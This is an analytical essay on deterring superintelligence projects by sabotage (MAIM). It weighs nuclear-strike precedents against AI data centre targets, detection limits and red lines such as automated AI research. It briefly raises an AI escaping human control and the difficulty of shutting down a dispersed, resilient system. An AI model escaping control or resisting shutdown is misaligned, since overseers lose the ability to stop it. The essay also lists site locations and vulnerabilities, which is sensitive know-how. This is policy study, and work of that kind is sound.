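Estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to several years. Fortune (2025) reported that the US Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated a few months. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that the agency had "low confidence" in this estimate, and that the former CIA director David Petraeus warned against reading too much into it. The Times of Israel's *American strikes only set Iran's nuclear program back by months* (2025) reported that Israel believed the delay was several years. In July, Al Jazeera's *US says its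 strikes degraded Iran's nuclear programme* reported that the Pentagon had settled on one to two years.

Some of this disagreement came from people answering different questions. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* distinguishes the time Iran needs to rebuild its programme from the time it needs to make one weapon. Iran could need years to replace its large enrichment plants but much less time to make a bomb, because it had a stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium.

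Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reports that before the June 2025 attack, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a nuclear weapon in about three to six months. Afterwards, they thought it would need nine months to a year. The attack therefore added roughly three to nine months, a short delay given the damage to the buildings.

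By late 2026, the damaged facilities were still out of action. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of them since June 2025 (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026). But nobody outside Iran could confirm what had happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. As of November, Iran still hadn't let inspectors return to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

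Iran had also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency says it doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

The immediate harm to the attackers was fairly small. Iran fired missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and at an American base in Qatar, where nobody died. But on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, partly to stop it from developing a bomb. The New York Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026) reports thousands of deaths. Iran also choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The US military had spent over $47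 billion on the war by late October (Stewart, 2026, *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion*). Two months into the war, US intelligence agencies hadn't changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a weapon.

American attacks in 2026 concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, leadership and military industry, so it would be unfair to count the whole war as a cost of the 2025 strikes or as a failed attempt to destroy the nuclear programme. But if a strike delays a programme by only a few months, the attacker may soon have to decide whether to strike again, and *c* should include the expected cost of that next round. A state that needed a five-year delay and gained six months from each strike would have to attack ten times.

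The strikes also tested a 2012 prediction by Fuhrmann and Kreps, who thought an attack on Iran was unlikely to work because its facilities were spread out, some might be secret, and Iran had enough expertise to rebuild quickly without foreign help. They seem to have been too pessimistic about how spread out the facilities were, since the attackers hit all the main known plants, but they were right to worry about secret facilities. Their prediction about rebuilding remains largely untested because Iran hasn't visibly tried to rebuild the bombed plants.

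The broader lesson from Iran is that *p* is the chance of destroying the target multiplied by the chance that losing it delays the programme for long enough. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, *p* is 0.27. With *qL* = 50, a strike is then worthwhile if it costs less than 13.5. A government that mistook the first probability for *p* would accept a cost of up to 45.

### Strikes that leaders considered and rejected

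Looking only at strikes that were carried out understates the cost of striking, because leaders try to avoid the most costly ones. Suppose they consider ten strikes, each of which would reduce their expected loss by 30. Five would cost 10 each and five would cost 60 each, so they carry out only the first five. A study of only those five would put the average cost of a strike at 10, when the average for all ten was 35.

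China in the early 1960s is probably the most important case in which the United States considered a strike and rejected it. President Kennedy was deeply worried that a nuclear-armed China would behave more aggressively, and Fuhrmann reports that the options included attacking nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs. American officials decided against an attack, partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. China tested its first bomb in 1964. Fuhrmann and Kreps think people tend to exaggerate the kind of danger Kennedy feared. If they are right, his estimate of *L* was too high, and even a successful attack might have been a mistake.

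The United States also considered attacking North Korea in 1994. Defence secretary William Perry later said the government had been prepared to risk a war. General Gary Luck warned that an Osirak-style raid would lead the North to invade the South. The United States and North Korea instead made a deal that avoided the immediate risk of war, but it didn't last, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

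India planned a strike on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved it, but India called it off at the last minute. India never attacked the plant, partly because officials feared international condemnation. Fuhrmann thinks a war might well have followed if India had gone ahead.

Two states sometimes judge a strike on the same target differently. In 2007, Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb Syria's al Kibar reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning. Israel then destroyed the reactor, and few leaders condemned the strike. Syria bulldozed the ruins. Perhaps Bush overestimated the backlash, or perhaps the United States would have faced more of it than Israel did.

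### How much of this applies to AI

The main reason for caution is that most of the countries that were attacked had no nuclear weapons. Some members of the American elite called for attacks on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered hitting China's nuclear facilities during a border crisis in 1969, but neither country went ahead. The only attack on a nuclear-armed state in Fuhrmann's survey came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor, and they landed nowhere near it. So the mild consequences of bombing Osirak are almost no guide to what China would face for attacking an American AI project, or what the United States would face for attacking a Chinese one.

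The evidence on *p* probably transfers better to AI, but it comes from a few dozen cases at most, fought with very different weapons, so it can't support a precise number. Foreign suppliers seem to matter a lot. Iraq couldn't rebuild Osirak because France refused to help, whereas Iran depended much less on outsiders. An AI project that relies on imported chips is more like Iraq's programme, while one with a domestic chip industry is more like Iran's.

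Knowledge also survives the loss of equipment. Iraq still had its scientists after 1981, and AI researchers would still know how to train their models after losing a data centre. A copy of a trained model is also easier to hide than 440 kg of uranium. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, says that bombs can't destroy knowledge but that killing scientists can destroy know-how, the practical skill needed to make a weapon work. Israel's assassinations may therefore have delayed Iran by more than the official estimates suggest. The skill needed to manage a huge training run may be similarly concentrated in a small number of people, which is a reason to expect that attackers would target them as well as buildings.

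Strikes can also make the next project harder to detect. Iraq hid its work from inspectors after 1981, and Iran has kept them away from the bombed sites since June 2025. Suppose the ability to strike again would be worth 30 to a state that had already found the project. If the first attack lowers the detection probability *d* from 0.9 to 0.4, the expected value of that ability falls from 27 to 12. This loss of 15 is part of the cost of the first attack, even if the target never retaliates.

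The biggest difference between Iran's nuclear programme and AI may be how much a delay matters. Six months made little difference to whether Iran could eventually build a bomb. If the leading AI projects are only months apart, a six-month delay could let a rival overtake the leader. A state that mainly fears domination might consider that a success. A state that fears any superintelligence would gain much less, because another project would soon reach the same point.

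## What a strike on AI infrastructure would have to disable

An attacker that wants to delay an AI project by a year has to destroy something the developer can't replace in that time. Destroying a trained model wouldn't work, because it is a file and its owner can keep copies anywhere. Chips and data centres are better targets, since nobody can copy them and the largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars. Disagreements about the success probability *p* are mostly about whether losing this equipment would stop a project or only slow it down.

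### The parts of an AI project

Developers usually train a frontier model in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns from an enormous amount of data, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. In *post-training*, developers refine its skills, sometimes with much less computing. During training they save checkpoints, which are snapshots that let training resume after a fault. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Checkpoints are several times larger because they also record the state of the training process, but they are still easy to keep in another city.

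The replacement times below are rough judgements.

| Part | Where it is | Can the owner copy it? | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly in large data centres | No | Months if the owner can divert chips from other work, years if it can't |
| Buildings | At a limited number of visible sites | No | Up to about two years |
| Power and cooling equipment | At or near each building | No | Months to years |
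| Trained models and checkpoints | Wherever the owner stores them | Yes | Hours or days if a good copy survives |
| Research knowledge | In documents, code and people's heads | Mostly | Little or no time, unless key people are gone |
| Staff | In a few companies | No | Years for the most experienced |

The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction through satellite images and permits. Rebuilding might be quicker, since the owner would already have the land and the permits. But Brookings notes that getting power and a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States, and that key components can be in short supply. An attack that ruined a site's electrical equipment could therefore keep undamaged chips idle for a long time.

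China would probably find chips harder to replace than buildings. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the American company Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, as its Chinese competitor Huawei. Nvidia also got nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte, so its total computing output was about 200 times Huawei's. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from an American foreign policy think tank, also finds a large gap, with Huawei falling short of half of Nvidia's output even if it made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027.

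A Chinese developer that lost a large site would depend on chips from elsewhere in China or from abroad. CFR estimates that if the United States allowed the export of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The United States could therefore prolong the disruption from an attack on a Chinese data centre by refusing to sell replacement chips. China has no equivalent control over Nvidia's sales, although American companies depend on chip factories in Taiwan.

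### Where the computing is

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres worldwide, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of power for their computers. Most of the large ones are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. Computing power is measured here in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it.

| Data centre | Location | Power for computers (MW) | H100-equivalents |
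|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Memphis, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Ohio | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Georgia | 636 | 769,000 |

These five sites have about 28% of the power in the database. In September, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch estimated that it covered 44% of the world's AI computing. If power is a fair guide to computing, the five largest known sites hold roughly an eighth of the world's total, and disabling all of them would leave about seven-eighths intact.

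Much less is known about China. The largest Chinese site with a detailed public estimate is in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 170 MW and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, between 5% and 6% of the figure for Colossus 2. Epoch expects it to reach 141,000 by early 2028. Only three of the 86 sites in the September database were Chinese. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a public display of the data, this count reflects what outsiders can verify from open sources. China's computing may be spread over many smaller sites, or Epoch may have missed some big ones.

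The list of targets also changes quickly. Epoch AI's estimate of Colossus 2's power rose from 946 MW to 1,246 MW during November. Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin should have 2,263 MW when it is finished in 2028, according to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch expects about 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

### The case that an attack would work

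Hendrycks and colleagues base their proposal on sabotage being relatively easy, and the buildings do look vulnerable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies large AI data centres in satellite images by their distinctive cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and nearby substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes Meta's planned Hyperion campus as nearly the size of Manhattan. A major power's intelligence services can certainly find sites that a small research group can locate with commercial images.

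Most developers can't afford to keep a duplicate data centre in reserve. A typical price is about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Total power includes cooling and other overheads, which add 20–50% to what the computers need. At that price, replacing Colossus 2 would cost around $50 billion. Its owner would also have to compete for chips with everyone else building a data centre.

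Brookings adds that an attacker could take a large cluster offline without destroying every chip, because the chips depend on power and cooling. But cutting a site off from the electricity grid may not be enough. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on how American authorities could stop an AI that had escaped human control, reports that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that cut their grid connections. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so they eventually need more fuel, but some new sites also have their own power plants.

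If a strike destroyed Colossus 2, the world's largest known site would be Abilene, which has 69% as much computing capacity. The capacity of the largest site has been doubling every seven months, so the strike would set the record back by only about four months. The loss would be modest for the United States as a whole but might be disastrous for SpaceXAI, which couldn't simply move into a data centre that Oracle had built for OpenAI. A rival that fears one particular company therefore has a much easier task than one that fears American AI in general.

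### Attacks on data centres so far

The best evidence on physical damage comes from the Iran war. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones attacked three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to Brookings, the drones damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and the water used to put out fires did further damage. Kahn (2026) reported a week later, in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, that the attacks had knocked the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments.

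A missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah on 11 March, and an Iranian drone struck an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, according to reports collected by Georgia Tech. Iranian state media also claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April, but the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) describes only limited shrapnel damage to an Oracle building after an interception. Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again on 21 July. Goldman reported in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres by August.

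Recovery has been slow. In mid-September, more than six months after the first attacks, AWS's Bahrain region was still effectively offline. In the United Arab Emirates, AWS had given up on recovering the data in one of its three availability zones, groups of data centres that it keeps apart so that they don't all fail together. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the company was still replacing equipment and promised only an update in the coming months. The repeated attacks and the continuing war presumably made repairs slower than they would be after a single strike.

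Most customers nevertheless got running again in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports permanent losses, but the data AWS wrote off in the UAE was data customers had kept in only one zone. It would be surprising if an AI developer that had spent billions of dollars on training made the same mistake by storing its only checkpoints beside its chips.

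This evidence is mixed for *p*. It suggests that cheap drones can put a data centre out of action for at least half a year. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) describes such sites as protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles. The Bahrain attacks also damaged several zones, which suggests that backups in the same area may all fail at once. But the Gulf is close to Iran. A data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia may have walls just as weak, but it is deep inside a nuclear-armed state, so a rival would find it much harder to reach.

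The customers' quick recovery may also be misleading. A bank can move its payment system to a few spare servers in another country, but a frontier training run needs hundreds of thousands of chips, and nobody leaves that many idle. The head of an AWS partner company told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. To resume training, a developer would probably have to take chips from its own customers or another company.

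Cyberattacks can destroy data without damaging buildings. In 2024, Ukrainian hackers wiped a Russian data centre with links to the military, according to Georgia Tech. No state is publicly known to have stopped a frontier training run by any method.

### Hundreds of targets

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the threat behind MAIM isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a serious objection, but its strength depends on how many targets the attacker would need to destroy.

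Suppose a project uses ten equal sites, and each attack independently has a 90% chance of destroying its target. The chance of destroying all ten is only 35%. If destroying eight is enough to stop the project, the chance of success is 93%. So dispersing a project protects it much better when it can continue with one or two surviving sites than when it needs most of them.

How much computing a strike must disable depends on how long the attacker wants to delay the project. If a training run has six months left and the developer loses a fraction *f* of its computing, the run will take another 6/(1 − *f*) months, assuming the rest works as efficiently as before. Losing half the computing delays the run by six months, and losing two-thirds delays it by a year. But if the developer loses two-thirds and quickly borrows enough chips to get back to two-thirds of its original computing, the delay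 shrinks to three months. A company may be able to borrow only a few chips, but a government willing to requisition them could draw on nearly every AI data centre in the country.

A developer could also spread one training run over several sites from the beginning, but chips in training constantly exchange results, and long distances slow this down. In December 2025, China activated a computing network that links 40 cities. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, published by Introl, a company that sells data centre services, repeats the claim that the network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. If this were true of frontier training, sabotage would be much harder, but a network can perform well on other tasks and still be poor at training a huge model.

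Sabotage becomes harder if AI progress no longer depends on large pre-training runs. Barnett and Scher think such runs might be relatively easy to sabotage, but that progress requiring only a little post-training on an existing model could be very hard to prevent. Running a finished model takes fewer chips than training it, and Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that can do this are more numerous, smaller and less visible. But running thousands of copies to do AI research around the clock would take a great deal of computing. Destroying the largest sites might therefore prevent the owner of a dangerous model from using it at full scale, even if the model survived.

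### Delay and denial

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the best-developed argument that sabotage would only delay AI. MIRI is an American non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, but it doubts that sabotage would stop projects.

MIRI argues that developers would probably notice interference with pre-training because they measure a model's performance closely throughout. They could then return to the last good checkpoint, losing only some progress. A software attack on hardware would have to work on different kinds of chips run by different operators, who could contain it by switching machines off. Even Stuxnet reached only about a tenth of Iran's centrifuges. Missiles and drones would also have difficulty hitting enough targets. MIRI concludes that sabotage would impose costs and delays, but that a state which expected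 to dominate the world wouldn't give up because of a delay. To deter such a state, its rivals would also have to threaten punishment.

The essay adds some evidence from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis. In two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. The writer had never seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, but admits that the sample is limited. The games also reflect what their designers and players thought plausible, so they can't independently confirm that those people were right.

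One strike probably wouldn't permanently stop a determined superpower, as MIRI argues, but it only has to cause a delay long enough to matter to the attacker. States differ in how long a delay they need. Suppose a strike has a 90% chance of causing a delay of at least a month, a 50% chance of at least six months and a 10% chance of at least two years. With the usual figures of *qL* = 50 and *c* = 10, a strike is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%. The same strike is therefore worthwhile for a state that needs six months to catch up, but not for one that needs two years to negotiate a treaty.

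Repeated delays can also add up to denial. A developer that loses three months of work every six months advances at half speed, and one that loses all six never finishes. But the victim learns something from each attack. Barnett and Scher ask whether the number of usable methods might fall to zero as both sides improve their defences, in which case sabotage would work only for a while. They also worry that governments may be too slow to develop the methods.

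MIRI suggests intervening much earlier, when a rival is making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. This would probably raise *p* considerably, because a developer whose data centre is still empty has no model to copy, and a country without advanced chip factories can't replace the chips it loses. But the attacker would be stopping ordinary AI along with the dangerous kind, and would have to justify attacking a project that had not yet done anything alarming.

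### Access to AI companies

A saboteur working quietly would first need access to the developer's computers or staff. Brookings names foreign intelligence services, non-state groups and insiders as possible threats to advanced AI data centres. They might steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), sabotage equipment or software, or keep covert access to watch or manipulate the AI.

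A saboteur who can read an AI developer's files can't necessarily change them, and access to its business records may not extend to its training clusters. Even a saboteur who reached the clusters would need to do damage that the developer couldn't quickly undo.

Suppose a state is certain to get into a company's business network. If it then has a 50% chance of reaching the training systems, a 50% chance of doing serious damage once there, and a 40% chance that the damage causes a long enough delay, the probability of success, *p*, is only 0.1. These percentages are invented to illustrate how even a frightening breach can leave a state with a low chance of successful sabotage.

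### Hardening and resilience

A developer can lower *p* through *hardening*, which makes each site harder to destroy, or through *resilience*, which makes the project better able to survive the loss of a site.

Hardening data centres looks expensive and unreliable. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground construction, jamming against drones and air defences, but doubts that these would protect a data centre against a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones or against disruption of its power supply. An insurance executive told Goldman that data centres are effectively giant warehouses full of very expensive equipment, and that not much can be done to harden them against bombs. MAIM's proponents think burying data centres would be too slow and costly to be practical. Governments may try anyway. The UAE was considering underground data centres in September, according to Tom's Hardware's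 *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

Resilience is more promising because one form of it, keeping checkpoints in several places, costs very little compared with training a model. Spare electrical equipment costs more, and dispersing a training run may slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy relies partly on this kind of resilience to deter conflict. Mazarr likewise recommends hiding, dispersing, and defending AI infrastructure and building in redundancy, so that nobody could expect to gain much from attacking first.

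Resilience is nearly the opposite of MAIM. In the earlier game with three outcomes, MAIM could produce peace by keeping *p* above 0.8, and resilience could do so by pushing it below 0.2. But even a resilience programme that would eventually reach 0.1 has to pass through the range in between, where the developer builds and the rival strikes, unless the developer finishes the programme before starting the project that its rival fears.

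Resilience has another drawback if the danger comes from the AI itself. Backup generators and extra copies that help a project survive an enemy attack also make it harder for its own government to shut down. Colgan and colleagues think American authorities couldn't lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI quickly enough. A country that dispersed its AI to deter China could make that problem worse.

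### A narrow band of security

MAIM also depends on data centres and AI companies having the right level of cybersecurity. Barnett and Scher explain that security has to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists, whom nobody can deter, from stealing advanced models, but weak enough for rival states to watch each other's progress and covertly sabotage it.

It isn't obvious that any level of security meets both requirements. Intelligence services have more money, patience and access to insiders than criminals do, so they should be more capable, but better AI tools might narrow the gap. If thieves become nearly as capable as states, a company that keeps out thieves will also keep out most states. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to protect their models, and no reason to stop improving their security while the Chinese government can still get in.

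Barnett and Scher wonder whether states could instead deliberately make their projects vulnerable to chosen rivals, and look for a politically acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers". A rival could then shut down a site without being able to steal a copy of what was on it. But each government would have to give its main adversary a reliable way to disable some of its most valuable property, and prevent anyone else from learning how to use that method.

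## Whether a state would know when to strike

A state that can wreck its rival's data centres still has to know when to strike. If it waits for proof, the rival may already have finished the dangerous work, but if it acts on suspicion, it may attack a company that was only running a chatbot. Deterrence can therefore fail even when the success probability *p* is high, if the detection probability *d*, the chance of recognising a dangerous project in time, is too low.

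### How much detection deterrence needs

In the earlier two-step game, the rival always saw whether the developer was building. Suppose instead that it notices a project in time with probability *d*, and strikes whenever it notices one. Building is then worth

*qG* × (1 − *dp*) − *k* − *dh*

to the developer. As before, *qG* is the expected prize, *k* the cost of building and *h* the extra harm from a strike.

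Let *q* = 0.5, *G* = 100, *k* = *h* = 5 and *p* = 0.9. A project is worth 45 to the developer if the rival misses it and −5 if the rival detects it. If the rival detects it with probability *d*, the expected payoff is 45 − 50*d*, so the threat deters the developer only if *d* is at least 0.9. At *d* = 0.8, the rival usually detects the project and its strike usually works, but the project is still worth 5 on average, so the developer goes ahead.

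Better sabotage doesn't make up for poor intelligence in this example. Even if strikes always work, *d* has to be at least 0.82. If *p* is 0.8, the rival has to notice every project. Extra punishment makes a bigger difference. If *h* rises from 5 to 50, the required *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.47. A state with mediocre spies therefore has a reason to threaten more than the project itself, which makes a wider war more likely.

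Detection takes more than finding a data centre. If a state has a 95% chance of finding the site, a 70% chance of recognising that the work inside is dangerous, and an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion soon enough to act, then *d* is only 0.53. The buildings are easy to find by satellite, so most of the disagreement is about recognition and timing.

### False alarms

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips. American officials conclude that China is surging ahead and activate their sabotage plans, but the chips were for a national cloud computing service.

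Suppose that one in five suspicious projects is dangerous, and that a state's analysts raise the alarm over 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 projects, they raise 18 correct alarms and 16 false ones. The state may still want to strike after every alarm. With *L* = 100, *c* = 10 and *p* = 0.9, striking a dangerous project cuts the state's expected loss by 45, so a strike is worthwhile whenever the chance that the project is dangerous exceeds 10/45, or 22%, even if the project is probably harmless.

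Analysts can always increase *d* by raising the alarm on weaker evidence. But this causes more false alarms, which weaken deterrence because a developer that holds back may be struck anyway. If harmless projects face a 20% chance of a mistaken strike, the required *d* rises from 0.9 to 0.92 when *h* is 5, and from 0.47 to 0.58 when *h* is 50. So a state that relies on heavy punishment to compensate for poor intelligence has to be especially careful to avoid mistaken strikes.

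### Seven conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay on why sabotage might only delay AI, also lists seven conditions that a deterrence regime has to meet. In slightly different words, they are:

1. The developer can't do what its rival fears without crossing the red line.
2. The rival can monitor the red line.
3. The rival can communicate clearly where the line is.
4. The rival has the means to carry out its threat.
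5. The rival has the will to do so, despite the cost to itself.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the developer stands to gain.
7. The developer responds to costs and benefits.

The rival's means correspond to *p*, its will depends on *c*, and the conditions about red lines mostly determine *d*. Abecassis thinks the main problem with MAIM is the lack of clear red lines that can be monitored.

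Abecassis objects that fully automated AI research, the red line that Hendrycks proposes, is the last point at which a state could react. An AI that writes software on its own is an acceptable product, and a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal may be only a short step beyond it. A red line drawn earlier, at the abilities that would make automated research possible, would probably also block progress in ordinary programming, because frontier models improve at many things together. Barnett and Scher give the example of a red line at some advanced level of hacking ability, but they leave open how visible such a milestone would be.

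Progress also comes in small steps. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor makes a series of gains that each seem too small to fight over. If AI does 70% of a company's research in the spring and 75% in the summer, a president seems unlikely to order a missile strike over the difference.

Even a precise test of a model can go out of date. Developers can improve a model considerably after its main training run, by refining it further or by adding software that lets it use tools and work for longer, and even they can't fully foresee these gains. An inspector who tested a model in March might not know much about what it could do in September.

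Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis points out that this is circular, because the threat is credible only if the state can tell when its rival crosses the line, and it needs inspections to tell. To get them, the state might have to threaten AI projects that aren't clearly dangerous, or targets unrelated to AI, and governments have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

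The problem may be less circular than Abecassis suggests, because everyone can see when a developer refuses inspection, and the refusal is evidence of danger. With the numbers above, a state that puts the chance of danger at 20% loses by striking, since 0.2 × 45 is less than 10. If a refusal raises that estimate to 30%, a strike becomes worthwhile, so the developer of a harmless project has a reason to let the inspectors in. But a refusal is weaker evidence if developers of harmless projects also refuse, as they might, since every frontier AI company has trade secrets to protect.

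### What a rival can see

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* disputes the common assumption that great powers will know how far their rivals have got and will recognise the last threshold before superintelligence. It lists "threshold observability" among the notable differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Satellite images can show where a data centre is but not what its chips are doing, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

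Arnold makes the fullest case, in an essay for AI Frontiers, that rivals would see too little to know when to strike. He argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

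It is hard to tell what a data centre is working on from how busy it is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company found early evidence in August that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted where staff could run it. The next week, the computing allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59%. But work on other models expanded to fill about 85% of the gap, so total use in the workloads that OpenAI analysed barely changed. A foreign agency that could only measure how hard the chips were working would probably have missed this shift. It would presumably also miss a shift the other way, from ordinary to dangerous work.

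Spies would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, some with several sites. If one of them made a sudden breakthrough, a rival state might get a few alarming reports and have no time to check them. It could wait for better information or attack at once. The developer would know that the rival might attack and might attack first to protect itself, and the rival would be aware of that risk.

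Spying on a rival's project can itself cause trouble, because an agent who can monitor the project can usually steal from it, and the rival may not believe that the agent came only to check on safety. Each side also has a reason to spread false information that makes its own project look less advanced.

Arnold thinks China could detect American projects more easily than the United States could detect Chinese ones. American companies have weak security, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. Chinese companies do release many of their models openly, however, which helps American analysts. If China noticed 95% of American projects and the United States only 60% of Chinese ones, deterrence in the game above would not be mutual. The threat of sabotage would stop American developers, but a Chinese developer could expect a payoff of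 45 − 30 = 15 from going ahead.

### Deterrence without a clear line

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. Their reply doesn't show that deterrence would work, because a developer has no reason to hold back unless it expects its rival to notice.

Their argument about speed is stronger. Abecassis worried that a recursion might be over too quickly for anyone to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time it needs to produce superintelligence at months to years. An intelligence service would therefore have more than one chance to recognise it. If the service has a 30% chance of doing so in any given month, and each month is independent, it has a 51% chance within two months and a 92% chance within seven. The strike would also have to happen before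 the recursion ended, so the time available for recognising it is somewhat shorter.

Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vague red lines by pointing to the law, which often uses words like "reasonable" and still constrains people. Tax law, by contrast, is unusually precise and fragile. A developer that doesn't know where the line is may keep well away from it.

Vagueness about the threshold works in their example of a cyberattack that might bring a nuclear response because everyone would notice the power grid going down, which puts *d* close to 1. Automated AI research may be hard to detect, and a vague threshold doesn't help with that. It could even make things worse, since a state with a vague red line and poor information can easily interpret harmless activity as a violation.

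If a red line at automated research turns out to be too late, Hendrycks and Khoja think that inspections and other transparency measures could let states commit to earlier ones. Abecassis would start with the earliest red lines, on chips and data centres, partly because they are much easier to monitor.

### How close AI research was to the line in late 2026

By late 2026, the leading companies had automated much, but not all, of their research. In September, OpenAI announced it had built an "automated research intern", which could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI aimed to have a fully fledged automated researcher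 by March 2028. At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, though people were still better at choosing goals.

So these companies hadn't crossed the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, mostly because people still decided which experiments to run and which results to trust. Satellite images can't show who makes those decisions. To find out, a spy would need to read the company's messages or recruit someone who attended its meetings.

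Even insiders found it hard to say how much AI had sped up their progress. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when AI has plausibly made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had, based on an investigation by METR, a research non-profit that had unusually deep access to the company. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated progress at about twice the historical rate but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

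A foreign government would have had much worse information than METR, and even METR's range runs from below the threshold to above it. Estimates of how much AI speeds up programming vary just as widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites figures from 1.04 to 4 times. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says the automation of AI research is unlikely to "happen" in a single recognisable event.

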